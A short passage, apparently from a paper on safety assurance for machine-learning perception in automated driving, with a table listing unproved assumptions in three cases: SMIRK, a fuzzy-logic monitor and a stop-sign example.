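Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test their assumptions about sensing and perception, and state more precisely what they assume about neural networks. They counted only assumptions that could turn out to be false, and left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". The table below applies the same standard to the three cases and lists their main unproved claims.

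| Case | Unproved claim | What the case relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Whatever the network mistakes for a pedestrian looks unfamiliar | Tests with four simple shapes |
| SMIRK | The driver brakes when SMIRK does not | Judgement of a workshop |
| SMIRK | The radar detects every pedestrian | A simulated radar |
| Fuzzy-logic monitor | The analysis covers every hazardous kind of miss | Assumption |
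| Fuzzy-logic monitor | Another monitor notices when the car leaves the ODD | Assumption |
| Fuzzy-logic monitor | The calculated crash rate is acceptable | Decision left to the user |
| Stop-sign example | The car is out of scope in at most 0.05% of cases | Vehicle data and expert estimates |
| Stop-sign example | The test images represent German roads | Assumption about the data |
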